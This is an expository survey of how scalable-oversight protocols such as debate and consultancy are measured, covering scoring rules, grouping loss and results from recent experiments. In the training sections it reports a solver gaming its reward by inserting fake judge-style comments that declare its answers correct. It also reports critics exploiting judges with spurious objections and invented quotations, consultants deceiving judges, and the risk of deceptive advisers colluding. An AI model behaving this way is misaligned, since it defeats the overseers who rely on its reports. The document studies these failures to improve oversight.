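On QuALITY, the same answers give 63% or 83% depending on how the researchers combine them. The MMLU reference is an estimate of what a committee of experts would score, and if the true figure were 95%, the first share would fall to 48%. Bowman and colleagues left out the fifth person on each task, who did unusually well alone, because sandwiching requires participants who lack the relevant skill. Including that person on QuALITY would have raised the average unaided accuracy from 49% to 57%, so the exclusion makes a failure to help harder to see.

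Even exact accuracies don't show which questions the judge gets right. If the judge is right on 76% of yes-or-no questions after a debate and 92% with the whole document, the two sets of verdicts could agree on anywhere from 68% to 84% of the questions.

Accuracy also overstates the skill of a judge who accepts every answer. If 80% of proposed answers are correct, that judge is 80% accurate. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports *macro-F1*, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it with how often the judge gives it when it is right. The judge in this example scores 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so the macro-F1 is 0.44.

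### The distance between probabilities

Suppose the full-information posteriors for two questions are 0.9 and 0.6, and a protocol leaves the judge at 0.6 and 0.9. Each of the judge's probabilities is off by 0.3, but accuracy is unchanged because the judge still answers "yes" to both questions, as a fully informed judge would. The average probability is also unchanged.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* captures this. For a posterior $q$ and a verdict $v$, it is

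$$D(q\,\|\,v) = q\ln\frac{q}{v} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-v}.$$

The gap is 0.226 nats for the first question and 0.311 for the second, an average of 0.27. It equals the expected logarithmic score from reporting $q$ minus that from reporting $v$, so it measures how much expected score the judge loses by not knowing the rest of $K$.

The squared distance $(v-q)^2$ is a milder alternative. The two measures can rank verdicts differently. If the posterior is 0.9, a verdict of 0.999 has a squared distance of only 0.01, against 0.09 for a verdict of 0.6. But the verdict of 0.999 has the larger divergence, 0.37 against 0.23, because the logarithmic score heavily penalises near-certainty that turns out wrong. Divergence suits decisions where false certainty is dangerous. It becomes infinite if the judge gives a probability of 0 or 1 on an open question, so developers who use it need to limit the allowed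 probabilities in advance.

### Separating the target's error from the gap

Often a developer has real outcomes as well as verdicts. The *Brier score* of a verdict is its squared distance from the outcome, $(v-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. Write $q$ for $P(Y \mid K)$ and expand:

$$(v-y)^2 = (q-y)^2 + (v-q)^2 + 2(v-q)(q-y).$$

Now average over all cases with the same evidence $K$. The claim is true in a share $q$ of them, so $q-y$ averages to zero. If the verdict depends only on $K$, the last term then disappears. The average of $(q-y)^2$ is $q(1-q)$, which leaves

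$$E[(v-y)^2] = E[q(1-q)] + E[(v-q)^2].$$

The total error is therefore the full-information posterior's own error plus the average squared gap. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives a general proof.

The half-informed lender gives a probability of 0.4 for each of the 300 firms that missed a payment. The full-information posterior is 0.5 for 200 of these firms and 0.2 for the other 100. The lender's Brier score of 0.24 is the sum of the posterior's own average error, 0.22, and the mean squared gap between the lender's forecasts and the posterior, 0.02. A perfect protocol would remove only the gap, leaving more than nine tenths of the lender's error.

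The identity holds under two conditions. The verdict must not contain information about the outcome from outside $K$, so the identity fails for a model that remembers the answer from training. And $q$ must match the real frequencies, so the identity also fails when the judge's prior is wrong. Suppose a lender's $q$ is 0.5 for seasonal firms with a missed payment, but only 20% of them default. If a protocol happens to leave the lender at 0.2, the Brier score is 0.16. The identity would give 0.34, the sum of the target's own error of 0.25 and the squared gap of 0.09. Closing the gap would worsen the score from 0.16 to 0.25.

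A developer can use this failure to check the reference. When both conditions hold, the protocol's Brier score minus the informed judge's should equal the average squared distance between their verdicts. Here the difference is −0.09 and the squared distance is 0.09, so something is wrong with the reference.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the gap further. Let $c$ be the actual frequency among all cases that receive the verdict $v$. Under the same conditions,

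$$E[(v-q)^2] = E[(v-c)^2] + E[(c-q)^2].$$

The first term on the right measures miscalibration, and the second, called *grouping loss*, measures information missing from the verdict. The lender who says 0.4 is calibrated, so the whole gap of 0.02 is grouping loss. If the lender overreacted and said 0.6, miscalibration would add 0.04. Training the lender to say 0.4 could remove that 0.04, but only a protocol that tells the lender about the seasonal trade can remove the other 0.02. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show how large grouping loss can be for a calibrated forecaster. If half of all cases have a posterior of 0.9 and half have 0.1, someone who always says 0.5 is calibrated and has a grouping loss of 0.16. A matching identity holds for the logarithmic score, with divergence in place of squared distance.

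*Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates grouping loss when the true posteriors are unknown. It takes cases with the same verdict and splits them by some feature of the evidence. If the groups have different outcome rates, the verdict has lost information. Splitting the lender's 300 firms by seasonal trade would reveal the full 0.02, while splitting them by an irrelevant feature would reveal none of it. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the grouping loss.

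### Whether arguing for the truth pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using the judge's accuracy to rate protocols. A judge who always believed the answer an AI system picked would be very accurate with today's mostly truthful models, but would provide no oversight.

They propose the *agent score difference*, which measures how much more an AI system earns by arguing for the truth. A researcher runs the protocol twice, once with the system arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. Let $p_T$ be the judge's probability for the true answer in the first run and $p_F$ the probability for the false answer in the second. The measure is

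$$\log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by another model. Three stronger models argued in five configurations, two of which included a calculator that the judge didn't have. The scores used squared errors instead of logarithms. On this scale, 2 is the maximum, and 0 means lying is rewarded as much as telling the truth.

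| Protocol | Agent score difference | Judge's score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy (4 versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.55 to −0.63 |
| Debate (4 versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.14 to −0.16 |

The judge's score is based on the assumption that the AI system argues for the truth more often when the reward for doing so is higher. Under the paper's formula, the system argues for the truth about 80% of the time when the reward difference is 1.4, and about 57% when it is 0.3. Consultancy did worst, apparently because the judge's own questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead. Debate did modestly better than the judge alone. For the judge alone, and for simultaneous debates between copies of one model, we can convert the reward difference back into the judge's average probability for the right answer, which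 is about 0.81 without help and 0.86 after the best version of debate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that the models' misalignment was simulated by prompts that told them which answer to defend. They also suggest measuring the worst cases, since a single harmful act that the judge misses could matter more than the average.

The measure is unsuitable when $K$ does not settle a question. Suppose the full-information posterior for "yes" is 0.6, and after a simultaneous debate the judge assigns "yes" a probability of $p$. The agent score difference is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ if the answer is yes and the negative of this if it is no, so its expected value is $0.2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 0.08 if the judge reaches the correct verdict of 0.6, but 0.44 if the judge reaches 0.9. A developer who selected protocols by this measure would favour ones that make the judge overconfident.

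### Shortfall

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a measure for the decision form of the target that also counts the cost of informing the judge. The *shortfall* of a protocol that shows the judge a selection $I$ is

$$\max_{J}\big\{E[U(x_J)\mid K]-p(J)\big\} - \big\{E[U(x_I)\mid K]-p(I)\big\},$$

where $J$ ranges over everything the AI system could have shown. For the hospital's contract, the best selection is the two linked pages. A protocol that shows only page 212 has a shortfall of about 85. One that makes the lawyer read all 3,000 pages has a shortfall of about 30, although the lawyer makes the right decision. For a forecast with a logarithmic score and free disclosure, the shortfall is simply the divergence $D(q\,\|\,v)$.

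A measured shortfall applies only to the cases measured, while the upper limit that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove would apply to a whole protocol. Measuring even one case requires knowing the best selection, so for now this is practical mainly in small constructed problems.

### Before and after training against the judge

Most experiments measure the gap only with prompted models, which shows how well the protocol works before any model has been trained against it. During training, the AI system gets thousands of chances to find what the judge wrongly accepts, so the gap may grow.

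A milder version of this problem appears when a system revises its work using the judge's comments. On an instruction-following test, Kumar and colleagues gave a system feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements the system met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling it to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. Each further round of the judge's feedback made the results worse.

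Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured the gap during full training. A model learnt to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge that never changed. They used an answer key to follow the judge's reliability, but kept it out of the training. Their measure was the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers of correct and wrong answers it rejects, the coefficient is

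$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and one who guesses scores about 0. The following invented figures for 100 answers show why it is useful.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Judge's accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 | 8 | 6 | 32 | 86% | 0.71 |
| After training | 74 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 79% | 0.34 |

The judge's accuracy has fallen by only 7 points, but it now accepts 20 of the 25 wrong answers. The reward, the share of answers the judge accepts, has risen from 62% to 94%, while the share of answers that are correct has risen from 60% to 75%.

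In the actual experiment, the model's best accuracy was 72.6% when the judge saw only its solution and 74.7% when a critic also argued against it. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3%. Debate closed 45% of the gap, but the gap is only 4.7 points, so a small change in accuracy changes that share a lot. At the lower end of its 95% interval, debate's accuracy would be 73.7% and the share would be 23%. The 77.3% ceiling also differs from the full-information posterior, because it comes from training on correct answers instead of from a better-informed judge.

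Developers should measure the gap at several points in training. A steady win rate doesn't show that the debaters have stopped changing, because both may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by having each side play against earlier and later versions of its opponent.

### Questions with no reference verdict

Many questions have no answer key, no reliable expert and no computable posterior. A developer can still test whether a verdict is missing something.

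The developer can withhold known evidence from the judge and add it later. Suppose an investigator has 20 documents about a disputed accident. The debaters read all of them, but the judge sees only what they quote. After the verdict, the investigator gives the judge a randomly chosen unquoted document. If the debate had already conveyed the effect of the whole file, the verdict wouldn't move. If the judge updates correctly, the average squared movement over many such cases is a lower bound on the average squared gap. For firms with a missed payment, learning whether trade is seasonal moves the lender from 0.4 to either 0.5 or 0.2. The average squared movement is 0.02, which is the entire gap because there are no other facts.

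If the judge's probability changes after seeing a document that the debaters didn't have either, the change doesn't show a flaw in the protocol. Even then, increases and decreases should cancel out over many cases. If the changes consistently favor one direction, the judge's verdicts are biased in the opposite direction.

The developer can also have fresh models read the finished debate and reward them for adding arguments that change the judge's verdict. A trick can sway a real judge, so an argument should count only if its effect survives a reply. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's idea of an inextensible message suggests stopping when any addition worth more than its cost has an effective answer. If 60 independent searches on randomly chosen debates find nothing, the developer can be 95% confident that such searches would succeed less than 5% of the time. This is only weak evidence about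 arguments that only a stronger model could find.

For forecasts, the developer can wait for the outcome and score the protocol against it. The gap can't be calculated from one protocol's Brier score, because the full-information posterior's own score is unknown. But that unknown score is the same for any two protocols tested on the same questions with the same $K$. Under the conditions of the Brier identity, the difference between the two protocols' scores therefore equals the difference between their average squared gaps. Detecting a small difference takes many outcomes. For example, the scores of the half-informed and fully informed lenders differ by 0.02, and it takes about 150 firms for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

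Whether an outcome is observed must not depend on the verdict. For example, a lender sees defaults only among firms that received loans, so it never learns which refusals were mistakes. Lending to a few randomly chosen firms that it would otherwise refuse would supply some of the missing outcomes.

### When experts disagree

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses questions that have no clear standard for a good answer and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about the safety of the next. Experts may disagree on such questions, and even those who agree may be making the same mistake.

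In one example, an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden objective). Together, the papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they could all fail at once if they rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Such dependence can be hard to find, because a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent.

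The same problem affects a reference made by averaging experts. Suppose each expert's probability has a typical error of 0.1. The average of ten experts has a typical error of 0.03 if their errors are independent, but 0.07 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In that case, adding more experts barely reduces the error. Panels of models have this weakness too. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries judged 89.61% of answers correctly, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

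An error shared by the reference and the protocol is worse, because it hides the gap. Suppose the full-information posterior is 0.6, but the experts who provide the reference and the debate's judge all overlook the same flaw. The experts might say 0.9 and the judge 0.88. The measured gap would be 0.02, while the real gap is 0.28. Training makes shared errors more likely. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI system that learns from human approval will tend to keep the errors that human reviewers miss, and similar reviewers will miss those errors too when they make the reference.

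Two kinds of test question could provide a more trustworthy reference. One is a task that is hard for a non-expert but easy for an expert, and the other is a research project that finished after the AI system's training data ends, so that researchers know the result but the system doesn't. In another proposed test, one team hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers then know what the hidden errors are, even if the overall question stays open. Where experts still disagree after seeing everything, a developer should report the protocol's distance from each expert, because their average may be a view that none of them holds.

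### Signs of a misleading measurement

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge does well with no help | The judge already knows the answers | Use questions written after the judge's training data ends |
| The share closed is above 100% | The informed judge missed something in $K$ | Have a second reader check the informed verdicts |
| The judge accepts more right and wrong answers alike | The protocol makes the judge more agreeable | Count the wrong answers accepted |
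| Confidence rises more than accuracy | The arguments persuade without informing | Compare stated probabilities with results |
| The longer speech usually wins | The judge is responding to length | Limit the length of speeches |
| The result depends on who was left out | The researchers chose after seeing the scores | Fix the rules for exclusion in advance |

Some of these signs appeared in the experiments above. In Bowman and colleagues' study, access to the assistant raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in early runs, the critic's speeches grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length.

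Writing predictions down before the experiment makes selective reporting harder. Kumar and colleagues committed to 83 specific predictions and were able to test 81. Fifty results went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the numerical threshold set in advance.

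## What experiments have found about the gap

The gap is easiest to measure when researchers hide a text from the judge. The evidence set $K$ is then the text, and a judge who reads it gives the full-information verdict unless they misread it. If the text is an obscure short story, the judge also starts with almost no relevant knowledge, so nearly everything they learn comes from the protocol. On mathematics and code problems, the judge can usually see all the facts but lacks the skill to work out what follows from them. Researchers then have no more evidence to show the judge, so they measure accuracy against an answer key instead.

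### Debates about a hidden story

In early experiments published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people about reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. Neither significantly improved human judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* groups these experiments with others in which the judge could see the passage, which leaves debaters less to reveal.

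In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw none of the story except short extracts quoted by the debaters, which the software marked as genuine. On average, the quotations in a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. The judge could also ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Most participants came from New York University's debate team.

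Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and used both people and models as judges. In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. In both studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate | With the text | Share closed by debate |
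|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) | 80% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | about 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% | 70% to 97% |

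Only the third row compares the same judge with and without the text, so it comes closest to measuring the gap directly. In the first two rows, the ceiling comes from asking debaters how clearly correct the official answers were. The 89% in the last row is the accuracy of QuALITY's own readers. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the true ceiling is probably higher. If the ceiling were 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap.

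Careful readers agreed on the answers to these questions, so the informed verdict is nearly always the correct answer. Accuracy is therefore a fair measure of whether the judge reached the full-information decision, but it is less informative about the judge's belief. Michael and colleagues also scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies.

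Without the length penalty, those averages would be roughly −0.8 and −1.1. Judges in human consultancies were right about three times in four, but their probabilities were no more useful than a constant 50% because the judges were too often confident and wrong. A calibrated reader who was right 92.5% of the time would score at least −0.38. On this scale, human debate closed at most about 40% of the gap, half the share measured by accuracy. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

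### Better debaters and better quotations

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 as the AI debater, while Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate with GPT-4 Turbo. Human judges were about equally accurate with consultancy in both studies (80% and 78%), but with debate they were 78% accurate in the first and 88% in the second. The most likely explanation is that the later debaters were better. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

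GPT-4 was also bad at lying, so testing consultancy with it makes the method look safer than it is. Human judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill by varying the model and the number of drafts it chose from. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. In debate, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues likewise found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges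 got wrong.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the quotations. A GPT-4 Turbo judge who saw only verified quotations was more accurate than one who also saw arguments, and one who saw only arguments was the least accurate. This suggests that debate narrowed the gap mainly by giving the judge pieces of $K$, and that the arguments widened it slightly. It doesn't make debate unnecessary, because the opposing sides still had to choose the quotations.

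### Missing facts and missing skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests to nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models served as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. Five other tasks used text questions with no article, on subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The table compares each judge's accuracy after debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without an article.

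| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

On the hidden-article tasks, each judge also answered with access to the article, and all four did best when they had it. Debate therefore closed part of the gap for three judges and none of it for the weakest. On the ninth task, which combined images and text, debate made no significant difference.

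A judge who hasn't read a story can still recognise a quoted sentence that settles the question, but one who can't do algebra may be unable to tell which of two debaters has made an algebra mistake. Debate helps that judge only if it reduces the dispute to a step they can check.

When the judge lacks skill rather than facts, the informed verdict has to mean something like the verdict the judge would reach with unlimited time or after hearing every good argument. None of the experiments on mathematics, code and logic described here measured that verdict, so their results are direct evidence only about accuracy.

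Some of the disagreement between studies comes from using consultancy as a baseline. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. When the AI system instead argued for the answer it had picked itself, consultancy gave higher accuracy than debate on the hidden-article tasks, where the system picked the right answer 88% of the time. But judges in consultancy accepted the system's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. With an opponent present, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also rejected some right ones.

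### When a critic helps

By 2026, researchers were looking for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who lacks skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, then labeled the answer right or wrong. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of that model also acted as critic and could agree with the answer or attack it.

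The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
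| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last two, it was no better, or better by less than a point. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough.

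The study has no full-access baseline, but the critic's performance roughly indicates what the judge could have learnt. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion came within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. If $K$ is what the AI system knows, debate brought the judge close to the system's performance in these pairings.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one success in detail. The problem was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, but the proposed program rejected only cases where $s$ was less than $n$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

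In one failed case, a program gave the wrong output when $n=0$, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss-20B judge made a table of checks that included a special rule for $n=0$, which the program did not have, and then confidently dismissed the objection. The judge already had all the evidence, so giving it more of $K$ would have made no difference.

The explanation rests on only five pairings. In the two failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge checked less, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

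The critic's first message provided almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, removing the later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. (2024) also found that extra rounds didn't help model judges. For a single verdict from models that haven't been trained for debate, one independent criticism may be enough.

### Checking a few facts can backfire

Checking can also lower accuracy when the judge can check only a few claims. One experiment used 106 questions about three invented continents. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could see a description of the continent. The judge couldn't, but could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

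| Facts the judge could check | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The last row covers only 39 debates, while each of the others covers 318. The larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one or two checks as with none.

Extra information can't lower an ideal Bayesian's expected score, so these judges must have misused the answers. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading answer from the fact-checking model. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the checker answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest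 debater and took it as support for the wrong answer.

The first kind of mistake is partly a flaw in the checker, which should have reported that the text didn't address the point, but the second could happen even with a perfect checker. The judges also weren't tested without a debate, so it isn't clear how much of their high accuracy came from the debates and how much from the wording of the answers.

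### Cooperation instead of opposition

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests whether the advisers need to be opponents. Two models act as advisers and independently answer a difficult multiple-choice question. If they disagree, they look for the point causing the disagreement, discuss it for up to five turns, and may change their answers. A much weaker model then judges. The test used 620 questions on which exactly one adviser was right at the start.

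| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Over both pairs, judges' accuracy averaged 62.1% with cooperation and 49.2% with debate. The debate figure isn't directly comparable with the unaided judge's much lower score, because the unaided judge had to choose among all the options, while the advisers narrowed the choice to two, one of them correct. Picking between those two at random would score 50%, so on average the debates didn't help these judges decide which side to believe.

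Cooperation did better mainly because the advisers settled the question themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore measures how often the advisers agreed on the right answer, and is little evidence of whether the judge reached an informed verdict. Always believing the stronger adviser would have scored higher, at 64.6%. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on the wrong answer, and cooperation scored about 38%, compared with 57% for two separate arguments.

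The paper assumes that the advisers are trying to find the truth. If they weren't, a judge who accepts almost every agreement would offer no protection. A deceptive adviser would only need to persuade the other adviser, and two deceptive advisers could agree with each other.

This result fits the finding that debate needs a judge who can check claims. Cooperation's advantage over debate was largest, at 6.3 points, with the weakest judges, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

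### The gap during training

Those experiments used models that had never trained against the judge. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the solver and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Debate closed 45% of the gap in the solver's accuracy, so the judge's reliability is more informative about the judge's verdicts.

When the judge saw only the solution, its verdicts became steadily less reliable during training. The solver learnt to add comments, written as if by the judge or a critic, that declared the solution correct. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

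When a critic trained alongside the solver, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver didn't develop these tricks. The critic found genuine gaps in solutions, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction.

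To test whether a less able judge needs a longer debate, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's reliability fell more slowly when the solver could reply to the critic, and the solver was then nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply, which agrees with the finding that one criticism is enough for a capable judge. However, with the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed.

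A further test bears more directly on whether the judge can take in what the AI system knows. The critic learnt to classify solutions accurately when it was rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when the reward was for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could acquire the relevant knowledge, but struggled to get the judge to act on it.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less encouraging result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learnt to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in this experiment could already solve most of its easier problems and was limited in how long it could reason. In their own experiment, they limited critics to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge. Neither result therefore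 shows whether debate training works in general.

### Changing minds in both directions

Judges in debates about hidden stories start with no opinion, but people overseeing AI systems often have one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One example was American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. Someone who thinks these airliners never existed is likely to believe that the policy supported early research, but it restricted an existing market. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and 507 people took part across five versions of the experiment.

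People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a consultancy. The rise was statistically significant, but the two groups began at different levels. Their final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily be chance, since the percentages correspond to groups of 92 and 80 people. When the final question was about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

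Combining several people's verdicts helped more. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before debates and 62.5% after them, and the accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate didn't improve accuracy further.

Results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief before judging. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 follow.

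| General belief | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92% → 75% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| Incorrect | 11% → 21% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Overall accuracy barely changed under either protocol because opposite changes cancelled out. Consultancy moved both groups' accuracy towards the middle, as expected when the consultant argues for each side equally often. Debate slightly strengthened whatever belief the model started with. But a model may treat a belief in its instructions as a role to play, so this doesn't show how it would revise an opinion of its own. Other models behaved differently, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when given an incorrect belief rising from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate.

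Khan and colleagues found that debate helped model judges a great deal, but their judges had much more to learn than those in the 2026 study. A model that hasn't seen a story answers about 50% of questions correctly before the debate, and a verified quotation from the story can settle a question. Most of the uninstructed models in the 2026 study already knew over 80% of the answers, and the debaters argued from general knowledge without a source text to quote. Debate could add little for these judges, and it gave the debater defending the wrong answer a chance to talk them out of the correct one.

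The human judges had more to gain, but we can't calculate how much of the gap their 57.6% closed, because nobody measured what they would have concluded with full information. If people who had read the sources behind each claim reached 95%, debate would have closed about 30% of the gap. If the sources confused those readers too and they reached only 65%, debate would have closed nearly 70%.
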